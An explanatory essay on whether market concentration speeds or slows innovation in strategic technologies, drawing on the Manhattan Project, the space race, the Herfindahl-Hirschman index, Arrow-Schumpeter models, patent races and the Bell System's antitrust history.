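# Does market concentration speed or slow innovation in strategic technologies?

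## What counts as concentration in a strategic technology?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of a market's sales, output or key inputs. A strategic technology is one that changes the military or economic power of the states that have it. Nuclear weapons, long-range rockets and advanced chips are the usual examples, and many governments now include advanced AI. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether innovation is faster when many firms compete or when a few large ones dominate. Defence officials have had a similar argument about whether to fund one weapons programme or several.

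People who favour concentration and people who favour competition can both cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Inside the United States it was a monopoly, with one government paying for the work, directing it and waiting to use the result. But the government began the work because it feared a rival, Germany. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), recounts that President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he thought the country could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon.

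The German threat was also much smaller than the Americans believed. Gosling writes that Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, and that Allied fears lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944. Houghton, in a study of American scientific intelligence, describes a belief until then that the German project was well ahead. The competitive pressure therefore came from American leaders' beliefs about a competitor, which a count of the states close to a bomb would not have measured.

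### Three levels of competition

Specifying who is competing with whom resolves most of the puzzle about what counts as concentration. States compete for power and security, firms compete for customers, and agencies of a single government compete for money and missions, as the US Army, Navy and Air Force did over missiles in the 1950s. A country can have fierce rivalry at one of these levels and none at another.

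*Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* (Erickson, 2018) describes how the US space agency, NASA, ran one coordinated Moon programme, Apollo, while private firms competed for its contracts. Several state design bureaus did the Soviet work, and their powerful chief designers feuded. NASA (2013) describes the Soviet lunar effort of the late 1960s as several efforts, all fighting for funds and patronage. Erickson attributes much of the Soviet failure to this rivalry, but Vasily Mishin, who took over the leading bureau in 1966, blamed "monopoly and secrecy" and wanted open competition between projects. Both can be right, because the bureaus were rivals but the state that owned them all held no open contest to choose the better design.

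The table below sorts cases by whether a government faced a rival state and whether it had one developer at home or several.

| | One developer at home | Several developers at home |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state abroad, real or feared | Manhattan Project | Soviet crewed Moon programme |
| No comparable rival state abroad | Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft shared by the American services | American particle accelerators, early 1930s |

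The bottom row contains the Joint Strike Fighter and the early particle accelerators. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, contrasts the fighter with the missile programmes of the 1950s, when several services raced one another and Khrushchev's Soviet Union was the enemy. The fighter had no comparable enemy or domestic competition. The accelerators, which were machines for bombarding atomic nuclei, did have competing builders. Ernest Lawrence built his first at Berkeley in 1930, and Robert Van de Graaff followed with a different design in 1931. Physicists at Cambridge were competing too, and were the first to split the atom, in 1932, but this rivalry was between laboratories. Governments had little reason to race because no one expected the machines to have a military use. Ernest Rutherford, who had led the field, dismissed hopes of practical atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

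The table groups firms and agencies together under "at home", which obscures the fact that Apollo was one programme with many competing contractors. It also treats two organisations as competitors merely because both exist. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, shows why that can be wrong. He draws on the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that a superior can judge subordinates more easily when they do the same task, because their results can be compared. American law and custom instead push the military services towards different tasks. Under the Pace-Finletter agreement, for instance, the Army gave up fixed-wing aircraft and the Air Force promised to support ground troops with its own. A bargain like that leaves two services whose work nobody can compare. Wood argues from theory and historical episodes and does not measure how much faster competing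 services would innovate, so his paper supports the distinction between separate organisations and competing ones better than it supports any estimate of the gain from competition.

### Measuring concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all actors:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one actor's share, written as a fraction, and the shares add up to 1. The index is near 0 when there are many small actors and reaches 1 when one holds everything. If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Competition authorities use percentages instead of fractions, so they would score the same market 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 on a scale that ends at 10,000. Squaring gives big shares extra weight, so the leader accounts for more than half of the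 index with 40 percent of the market.

*Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines defines a market as "highly concentrated" if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. A market divided equally among five firms, at 2,000, exceeds that threshold, but one divided among six, at 1,667, does not. When firms with percentage shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab. If the two smallest developers in the example merged, with shares of 20% and 10%, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. American authorities presume harm to competition when a merger in a highly concentrated market adds more than 100. The threshold is a matter of judgement. It was 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines, and the 2023 guidelines restored an older figure.

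For a strategic technology, it is often harder to decide which quantity to measure shares of. Analysts can use sales for chips, but a weapon that nobody has built yet has no sales, so they must use budgets, staff or control of a scarce input, each of which may give a different answer. When comparing states, political scientists use shares of world capabilities and call this measure system concentration.

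A high HHI does not necessarily mean weak competition. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) emphasizes contestability, the extent to which a better product can win sales from the current leader. Suppose two markets both have an HHI of 3,000. In the first, customers can switch suppliers in an afternoon and the leader has changed three times in ten years, so the current leader has to keep improving to hold its position. The leader in the second market does not, because switching would require customers to retrain a whole workforce, and its position has been safe for a generation.

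Shapiro also explains why innovative markets tend to look concentrated. Research is a fixed cost, which favours firms large enough to spread it over many sales, and a firm that succeeds may take most of the market. Anyone who measures market shares afterwards may then mistake the firm's dominance for the cause of the innovation rather than its result.

A technology can also have several rival developers and very little contestability. In 1962 a Soviet commission compared rocket engines for the N-1 Moon rocket and chose Nikolai Kuznetsov's over Valentin Glushko's. Air & Space's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* points out that in a market economy the loser would be expected to move on. But Glushko had friends in the Communist Party, and he joined forces with another designer, Vladimir Chelomei. A better engine did not settle who got the work, even though the number of design bureaus would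 make the Soviet programme look competitive.

Concentration can also occur among buyers. A monopsony is a market with one buyer, such as a defence ministry buying fighter aircraft. The Department of Justice's *1984 Merger Guidelines* (1984) noted that buyers' market power shifts wealth and misallocates resources much as sellers' power does. A sole buyer may also face only a few sellers. Northrop Grumman was one of four companies able to supply the US government with missile systems when it bought the rocket-motor supplier Orbital ATK in 2018, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Regulators allowed the deal on condition that Northrop keep selling motors to the other three. The contestability of a market with one buyer depends largely on how that buyer runs its competitions for contracts.

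### What "innovation" covers

People who disagree about whether competition speeds innovation are sometimes talking about different events. Invention is the first working version of something, adoption is an organisation's decision to use it, and diffusion is its spread to others. With nuclear fission, these happened years apart and in different countries. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States heard the news a few weeks later and was the only country to build a weapon from it during the Second World War. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

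In *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*, Raska (2020) describes three stages in how armed forces adopt a new technology: speculation, experimentation, and implementation, when the force changes its units, training and doctrine. He also distinguishes between emulation (copying another military), adaptation (adjusting existing methods) and innovation. A state that copies well can close a military gap without inventing anything.

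Concentration could easily affect invention and diffusion in different ways. Shapiro notes that large firms often speed the adoption and diffusion of things they did not invent by buying inventive start-ups or licensing their work. Slow diffusion would count as a failure in a study of consumer electronics, but the owner of a weapon usually wants it.

The direction of research, meaning which problems get the effort, also matters. Erickson describes Soviet engineers choosing simple, available components to achieve "firsts" in space quickly, while the Americans invested heavily in research facilities and skills. The Soviet Union got its firsts, but its bulky electronics later made the Moon rocket's task harder. The hurried approach therefore looks excellent if judged in 1961 but not in 1969.

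Safety is a separate outcome from the pace of innovation. Developers in a hurry may skip tests, but having rivals may also make them more careful if customers punish accidents. A faster pace therefore doesn't tell us whether harm will rise or fall. In AI, the corresponding distinction is between capability work, which lets systems do more, and safety work, which makes them less likely to cause harm.

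### The two claims, and what would decide between them

The strongest case for competition rests on three claims. First, a dominant developer already enjoys the rewards of its position, so it has less to gain from replacing what it sells, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued about monopolists in 1962. Second, a funder with only one developer has nothing to compare it with and may not notice that the developer is slow. Third, when nobody knows which technical route will work, independent teams are more likely to try several. If these claims are right, removing a capable rival slows progress even if the survivor inherits the rival's money and staff.

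The case for concentration starts with the cost of innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms had done more for progress than small competitive ones, and that temporary market power was the reward that made invention worth paying for. Strategic technologies need expensive facilities and scarce specialists, and rivals duplicate both. In the 1950s, the US Air Force and Navy each spent $200 million developing missiles with practically the same range, speed and explosive power, according to Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles*. On this view, merging two efforts should produce results faster, because the money spent on duplication can go toward solving the technical problem.

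Both claims appear in current policy, sometimes within the same institution. The European Commission published draft merger guidelines in April 2026. Mondaq's *A New Era for EU Merger Control* quotes a passage that says innovation and investment can benefit from "a degree of consolidation". Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Proposes Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the Commission's president spoke of helping companies to scale, while its competition chief stressed preventing "an accumulation of power that can be abused".

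Shapiro thinks Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible, and he is mostly persuasive. A firm has good reason to innovate when it can win sales by outdoing its rivals and can expect to keep some of the gains for a while. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns what happens when one of a few capable developers disappears.

The best evidence on how concentration affects innovation would come from a change in the number of developers while the budget, the foreign threat and the state of the science stayed roughly the same. A court order, a merger or a cancelled programme can come close. Researchers would then have to track invention, adoption and safety separately. The Moon race falls well short of this standard. By Erickson's account, the Soviet Union spent about twice as large a share of its national income on space as the United States did, but far less in absolute terms. Its leaders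 also approved a Moon landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy had committed the United States to one. Feuding among Soviet designers probably hurt their programme, but the comparison cannot show how much.

Famous cases also introduce selection bias, since people study the Manhattan Project because it worked. Without counting failures, nobody can tell whether competing teams or single programmes succeed more often. Suppose competing teams tried sixty times and had six great successes, while single programmes tried four times and had two. Competing teams would account for six of the eight successes, but their success rate would be 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for single programmes.

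Gosling's history covers wartime work on the atomic bomb in Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, none of which produced one before the war ended. German occupation stopped the French, the British lacked the resources, Japan ran short of materials, and the German government never managed a coherent strategy. Having a dangerous enemy was not enough to ensure success, and neither was having a single customer with foreign rivals. Raska wrote in 2020 that China's arms industry faced "no real internal competition" and still trailed Western producers in most military technologies, though he also blamed corruption, fragmented bureaucracy and poor quality control. China's arms industry therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as the Manhattan Project, despite its weaker results.

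The cell next to it is just as mixed, containing both the Soviet Moon programme and Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile. The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight* reports that the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky credits Polaris to the Navy's fear of losing the nuclear mission to the Air Force. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists competition between services and programme managers' pursuit of funding among the causes of inflated forecasts for new weapons. The promises a project made while competing for funds are therefore poor evidence of how rivalry affected its speed.

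## Should a monopolist innovate more or less than competing firms?

Economists usually approach this question by asking how much more a firm would earn with an invention than without it. Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, points out that Schumpeter and Arrow focused on different parts of this comparison. Schumpeter worried that competition after an invention reduces the inventor's reward. Arrow was interested in competition beforehand, which reduces what a firm earns without the invention and so gives it more reason to innovate.

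### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Large firms can pay for research that small ones cannot. Small firms can look for outside money, but Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, notes that a project's promise may be easier to explain to someone inside the organisation than to an outside investor, who knows less about it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, accepted part of this argument. Nobody can buy full insurance against failed research, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. A corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. Shapiro thinks the financing argument matters much less now that venture capital is plentiful. It probably still matters more for projects too large for venture capitalists to fund.

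A better process is also worth more to a larger firm. A method that saves $10 a unit is worth $10 million a year to a firm that makes a million units a year and $10,000 to one that makes a thousand. The small firm could make up the difference by growing quickly or licensing the method, so this argument holds only if both are difficult.

A firm must also be able to keep some of the gain. If rivals copy an invention immediately, they push its price down to cost and the inventor never recovers the research spending. Patents help, but Arrow doubted that any patent law could let an inventor capture an idea's full value. He imagined someone discovering, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Other inventors would then examine chemically related metals and benefit from the discovery without paying for it. According to Baker, a dominant firm has less to fear from imitators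 because they lack its reputation and existing customers.

### Arrow's replacement effect

Arrow set aside the problem of copying and compared what the same invention would earn in a monopoly and in a competitive market. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut this to 50.

In a competitive industry, the price before the invention equals the unit cost of 60, and buyers take 40 units. An outside inventor can license the new method for up to 10 a unit, because producers would go back to the old method if the royalty were higher. At a royalty of 10, the price stays at 60 and the inventor earns 10 × 40 = 400.

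A monopolist facing this demand earns the most by setting its price halfway between its unit cost and 100. Before the invention it charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 20 × 20 = 400. (The inventor's royalties are also 400, but only by coincidence.) With the invention it charges 75, sells 25 units and earns 25 × 25 = 625. It gains only 225, because the new profit replaces the 400 it already earned. It also sells fewer units than a competitive industry would, so it has fewer units to save money on.

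If the research costs 300, the outside inventor will do it and the monopolist will not. The research would be worth doing for society, because free use of the new method would lower the price to 50 and make buyers better off by 450. This gain also exceeds the inventor's 400, which illustrates Arrow's further claim that even competitive markets give too little incentive to invent.

Arrow's result depends on the monopolist being secure. He assumed that nobody else could invent, and he classed a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge as closer to competition. In his competitive case, only the producers compete; the inventor has no rival in research and collects the whole royalty. The comparison therefore shows that a secure monopolist has a weak incentive to invent, but it doesn't show that ten laboratories would invent sooner than one.

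The size of the invention matters too. If it cut the unit cost to 10, a monopolist using it would charge 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so nobody using the old method could compete. Economists call such an invention drastic, and in this example any new cost below 20 would qualify. The outside inventor would now earn 45 × 45 = 2,025, and the monopolist would gain 2,025 − 400 = 1,625. Baker describes the replacement effect as strongest for drastic inventions. That is true of the absolute gap between the two incentives, which rises from 175 to 400, but the inventor's incentive falls from 1.8 times the monopolist's to 1.25 times. A secure monopolist's incentive is therefore weakest, relative to the outside inventor's, for small improvements.

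### What changes when an entrant threatens

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that a monopolist is secure from entry. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) presents their argument as an auction in which an incumbent monopolist and an entrant bid for a patent by spending on research.

The original invention cuts the cost from 60 to 50. If the entrant wins and the two firms compete on price, the entrant charges just under 60, sells about 40 units and earns 400, while the incumbent earns nothing. If the incumbent wins, it remains a monopolist and earns 625. The entrant will therefore bid up to 400 and the incumbent up to 625, so the incumbent wins with a bid slightly above 400. This is pre-emption, and it reverses Arrow's ranking. The incumbent innovates even though it keeps only about 225 after paying for the research, compared with the 400 it earned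 before anyone threatened it.

The table shows the most that each party would pay for the invention.

| Party | Cost falls from 60 to 50 | Cost falls from 60 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor licensing to a competitive industry | 400 | 2,025 |
| Secure monopolist | 225 | 1,625 |
| Incumbent facing an entrant | 625 | 2,025 |
| Entrant | 400 | 2,025 |

The incumbent outbids the entrant in the middle column because a monopolist earns more than two competitors combined. Price competition makes this difference especially large. If the firms chose quantities instead of prices, the incumbent would still earn 100 after losing the patent, so it would bid at most 525. The entrant would still bid at most 400. The incumbent's advantage disappears when the invention is drastic, because whoever wins the patent becomes a monopolist.

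An auction also assumes that the highest bidder is certain to get the invention. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found the opposite result when research may fail: the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. This is a version of the replacement effect, because the incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds and so has less reason to hurry. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the disagreement came from assumptions about who moves first, not from uncertainty. Vickers concluded that no order of moves is entirely satisfactory in models where each firm sets its research spending once. If the incumbent bids first, it has to spend about 400 on research to keep the entrant out. If the entrant bids first, it expects to lose and bids nothing, so the incumbent can win by spending almost nothing.

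Resale weakens the argument further. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that it assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. An entrant that won the patent in this example could sell it to the incumbent for between 400 and 625, and both would be better off than if they competed. If firms can make such sales, an entrant that is better at research wins the race.

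Pre-emption becomes harder when several inventions would let a rival in, because the incumbent has to win all of them and the entrant needs only one. Vickers worked out a case in which each patent is as good as the incumbent's existing technology. If the firms would compete on quantity, buying every patent is profitable only when there is just one. If they would compete more fiercely, the incumbent can afford to buy more, because an entrant that expects a price war will not bid much for any of them. This seriously limits pre-emption in a strategic technology with several promising technical routes. An incumbent that wins a patent may also leave it unused, so pre-emption can speed up invention without speeding up adoption.

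Some evidence suggests that leading firms have stronger incentives to innovate than Arrow's monopolist. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) describe work they did with Richard Blundell in the 1990s, using a record of more than 4,000 important British innovations. Industries that opened to imports or became less concentrated later innovated more. Within an industry, however, firms with larger market shares innovated more, and each innovation raised their stock-market value by more. This is consistent with leaders innovating to pre-empt the rivals they still face. It is not evidence that a secure monopolist would innovate more, since industries with more competition produced more innovation.

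### The inverted U

If competition both encourages and discourages innovation, the balance may change as competition grows. The inverted-U hypothesis is that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, built a model that can produce this shape and looked for it in British data.

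Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either at the same technological level or one step apart. A leader cannot get two steps ahead, because the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader innovates. The leader therefore does no research. "More competition" means firms at the same level are less able to collude on prices.

Firms that are neck and neck do more research when competition increases, because they earn little while they are level and so gain more by moving a step ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect, and it resembles Arrow's argument. A laggard does less research when competition increases, which is Schumpeter's effect. It already earns nothing, and the best it can do is draw level with its rival, which is a poor reward if level firms compete away their profits.

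Competition also changes how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a leader and a laggard. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so a larger share of industries stay evenly matched and extra competition mostly encourages research. When competition is strong, one firm soon takes the lead and laggards are slow to catch up, so a larger share of industries have a discouraged laggard and extra competition mostly reduces research.

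The model gives exact rates of research for both kinds of firm:

neck-and-neck firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

laggard: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

Here π is a leader's profit and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying alone. Competition, Δ, ranges from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they do not collude. The next table gives an example with π = 0.5 and h = 0.3. Its last column includes a laggard's catching up as an innovation, as in the model.

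| Competition (Δ) | Research rate, neck-and-neck firm | Research rate, laggard | Industries that are neck and neck | Innovations per industry per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

Innovation peaks in the middle row, but only about 2 percent above its level at either end, because the two effects are both large but nearly cancel. Other values of π and h give no peak. Aghion and colleagues prove that innovation in their model can also rise steadily or fall steadily as competition increases, so establishing the inverted U takes evidence as well as theory.

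Their evidence came from 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, after subtracting the cost of capital. A score of 0.9 means a margin of 10 percent, and a score of 1 means price equals cost. They preferred margins to market shares because many of the firms sold abroad, which would make concentration within Britain misleading.

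Across 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year, patenting rose with competition until the competition score reached about 0.95, then fell. That score was close to the median, so many industries lay on each side of the peak. Successful innovation can itself raise margins, which would make competition look worse for innovation than it is. The researchers therefore used changes in competition that came from policy: the privatisations of the Thatcher years, the European single market and interventions by Britain's competition authority. The curve kept its shape, and it was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close, as the model predicts. Research spending followed a similar curve, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

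Later studies of the curve have given mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen list supporting evidence from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France. But Hashmi (2013) found that innovation fell with competition in American data. He suggested that British industries might be closer to neck and neck than American ones, but said differences in the data could also explain the result. Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis (2017) found a positive relationship in Spain. Their version of the model adds a reason for laggards to innovate, because fiercer competition can put them out of business. Studies in Sweden and Japan also cast doubt on the curve.

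Correa (2012) re-examined Aghion and colleagues' model and found a break in 1982, when the United States created an appeals court that handles patent cases. Competition and innovation rose together before that year and had no relationship afterwards. This finding is more awkward for the original curve than a different result from another country would be, because it suggests that a change in patent law may have helped produce the curve.

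Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well" and that the average relationship between competition and innovation is more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so this assessment is not independent. The conclusion about the average looks safer than the one about the inverted U, because studies that find no inverted U disagree about what they find instead, and several find that competition helps.

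The curve is also hard to apply to a technology with three or four developers, because its horizontal axis measures profit margins rather than the number of firms. Two firms in a price war would count as highly competitive. Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist at the European Commission's competition department, has argued that the most disputed mergers usually happen in markets with little competition. That would put them on the rising part of the curve, where losing a competitor slows innovation.

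### Shapiro's three tests

Whinston thinks the evidence is confusing because these models change competition before and after an invention at the same time. A merger is a more specific event, and its effects can be clearer. He cites a simulation by Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire of an industry that usually has three or four active firms, all trying to improve their products. In an extreme case, where every firm and every potential entrant merged into one, innovation fell dramatically. Buyers' gains from the market dropped from about 300 to 115, while industry profit rose from 70 to 218.

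Shapiro starts from the same distinction in trying to reconcile Arrow and Schumpeter, and replaces the general question about competition with three tests. Contestability addresses Arrow's concern about firms that will keep their customers whether or not they innovate. Appropriability, which was Schumpeter's concern, is the share of an invention's benefits that the inventor can keep. Raising it for one firm can lower it for others, so a broad patent may encourage its owner to innovate but discourage other firms. The synergies test is whether combining assets would make firms better at research. For example, a company with a promising drug may achieve more by combining with one that knows how to run trials.

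None of these tests refers directly to the number of firms or their market shares. Shapiro still concludes from them that when two of the very few firms doing similar research want to merge, regulators should presume the merger will slow innovation unless the firms show otherwise. The worked example supports this rule. An incumbent facing an entrant would pay up to 625 for the invention. If the two merged and no one else could enter, the merged firm would be Arrow's secure monopolist and would pay only up to 225, so a research project costing 300 would no longer be worthwhile. The merger would have to bring large savings in research costs, or much better protection from copying, to offset this.

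Shapiro applies the rule to Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission reviewed their merger in 2003 and 2004 and let it stand. Its chairman argued that research had not established any general causal relationship between competition and innovation. Shapiro agrees with this but thinks it was the wrong basis for the decision, because the case involved the loss of one specific rival. His rule seems the better way to decide such cases, although it leaves regulators with the difficult job of judging promised synergies before anyone can observe them.

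### Patent races

The tests are more about whether a firm wants to innovate than about how quickly several firms will succeed. Economists have studied speed with models of patent races, in which the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Vickers compares two early models, by Glenn Loury (1979) and by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980). In both, a firm chooses its research effort at the start, and more effort raises its chance of success at every moment. The expected wait for the invention is 1 divided by the firms' combined success rate. One laboratory with a rate of 0.2 a year would take five years on average, while four laboratories with rates of 0.1 each would have a combined rate of 0.4 and an expected wait of two and a half years.

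In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research upfront. When another rival joins, each firm does less research because it is less likely to win, but total research rises and the invention arrives sooner. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go and stop when one succeeds. Another rival leads each firm to do more research, so the invention again arrives sooner. With free entry, firms in Loury's model are too small to work at the lowest cost, so fewer firms could do the same research for less money, while firms in Lee and Wilde's model exceed the lowest-cost scale.

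Both models assume that each laboratory's luck is independent of the others'. If the laboratories all depend on the same uncertain fact of nature, an extra one adds much less, since they will tend to succeed or fail together. Vickers found that fewer firms take part as this correlation increases.

A race can also attract too much research. Each firm spends money to beat the others to the prize, but society gains little from having the same invention a month earlier. Baker considers this possible in theory but not the normal case, because studies usually find that the public gains far more from innovation than the innovators do. Griffith and Van Reenen likewise report that in most estimates the benefit of knowledge spreading to others outweighs the waste from firms taking each other's business. Neither model includes harm from the invention itself, and races with a shared risk of catastrophe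 need different models.

The models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde also omit a basic feature of a race, that competitors can see who is ahead and react. Christopher Harris and Vickers added this in the 1980s. In their model, once one firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up and the leader carries on as if it had no rival. The lead required depends partly on the distance left to run, but a follower will also persist for longer if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. A firm that mainly wants to stop its rival from winning, as incumbents often do, has an advantage too.

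The follower gives up completely because the model leaves out chance. When Vickers modeled progress as uncertain, followers kept making some effort, but both firms slowed markedly once one had a lead. They competed hardest when they were close together and, in a race with a fixed finish, when few stages remained. A technology with two developers may therefore advance quickly while they are level and slowly after one pulls ahead, even though the number of developers has not changed.

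Vickers also considered a series of races in which the winner of each starts the next with an advantage. Intense competition for customers can make a leader more dominant over time, because being ahead is worth much more than being level. Milder competition can let firms overtake one another repeatedly. Aghion and colleagues found a related pattern in Britain, where the productivity gap between the best firm and the others was wider in more competitive industries.

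## What happened when dominant technology firms gained or lost rivals?

The Bell System is the only company the United States has broken up under its main law against monopolies in the past hundred years, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). This telephone monopoly, whose laboratories invented the transistor, lost control of its patents in 1956 and of its local telephone companies in 1984. Because the two interventions removed different parts of the monopoly, they are a good test of the common claim that monopolies invent quickly but are slow to use their inventions.

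### How Bell paid for basic research

The American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned the Bell System, which included the telephone network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research arm, Bell Labs. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T controlled 98 percent of US long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of telephone equipment because Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from it.

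Regulators set Bell's prices to cover its costs and give it a permitted return on its investment. Bell could therefore recover its research spending through telephone bills, and no competitor could undercut it by doing less research. The whole Bell System spent only 2 to 3 percent of its revenue on research between 1966 and 1982, but that revenue was very large. Bell Labs had about 6,000 employees in 1950. A third of them were scientists and engineers, roughly 1 percent of all the scientists and engineers working in the United States.

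Bell's size also made basic research more worthwhile. When it founded the laboratories in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, but Bell assumed that basic research would eventually be useful somewhere in such a large business. The work produced information theory, the solar cell and, in 1947, the transistor, the electronic switch on which modern computers depend.

Federal investigators reported in 1934 that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. Many of the unused inventions may have been worthless, but some were not. Watzinger and Schnitzer describe an answering machine that Clarence Hickman developed at Bell Labs in 1934. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected customers to make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. In this case, the replacement effect delayed the use of something Bell had already invented.

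The transistor spread much faster, partly because the government was suing Bell. The Department of Justice sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for transistor licences. In April 1952, Bell held a nine-day symposium where it explained the technology and showed its factory to people from 40 companies. Thirty companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance royalties.

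Watzinger and colleagues estimate that, from 1953, other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents 52 percent more often than expected. They warn that this figure may be unreliable because no other patents were really comparable. Citations did not rise much further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956, so offering licences to anyone on standard terms probably mattered more than the price. The armed forces also helped the new chip firms by buying many of their early products.

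Bell Labs would be hard to replicate. Bell's customers had no other telephone company, and its regulators let it charge them for research. The antitrust suit gave Bell a reason to share the results, and Watzinger and colleagues think its licensing would probably have been less generous without the suit. A company with the same monopoly but no antitrust suit against it might have withheld the transistor, as Bell withheld the answering machine.

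### Freeing the patents in 1956

Bell avoided a break-up in the 1950s because the Department of Defense relied on its research. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar and worked on about a thousand other wartime projects. The defence secretary told the attorney general that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In the settlement of January 1956, known as a consent decree, Bell kept its structure but agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of all American patents in force, free of charge. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

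The decree gave outsiders access to Bell's inventions without changing who controlled the telephone market, so researchers can study the effect of access alone. Watzinger and colleagues measured how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, as a sign that inventors were building on them. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had as many early citations. The two groups had similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than expected from the comparison group. That period begins when companies could have known that a settlement was coming and ends when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

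General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licensing agreements with Bell, and the decree excluded them from the free licences. They did not cite Bell's patents more often after the decree, so growing interest in Bell's fields is unlikely to explain the increase in citations by other companies.

The effect was small in absolute terms, at one extra citation a year for every 50 patents, or fewer than 1,000 over six years for all the patents Bell had to license. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, which appears to be an earlier draft, put the increase at 7 percent, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

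Newcomers did most of the new work. After the decree, individual inventors and young, small firms cited Bell's patents 32 percent more, compared with 6 percent more for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sale price and preferred to swap licences, which disadvantaged firms with few patents of their own.

The researchers found no clear increase in citations in telephone equipment, the field over which the government had sued. About 42 percent of the freed patents were most useful in that field, yet almost all the extra citations came from other industries. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A rival could legally copy Bell's best designs but had almost nobody to sell them to. In Shapiro's terms, the decree made Bell's inventions less appropriable without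 making its market contestable.

This is good evidence that Bell's patents had slowed the use of its inventions. It is weaker evidence on whether patents had encouraged Bell to invent, because Bell had already done the research when it lost the royalties. Bell Labs doubled its staff to 12,000 between 1950 and 1960, but telephone customers were still paying for it through regulated prices. An ordinary company that expected to lose its patents might well do less research. Bell did shift its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

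### Breaking up the telephone monopoly in 1984

Competitors kept complaining that Bell was shutting them out, and the government sued again in 1974. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms at the start of 1984. These firms had to give all long-distance companies equal access to their networks and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Labs, so the main change was that other firms could compete for their customers.

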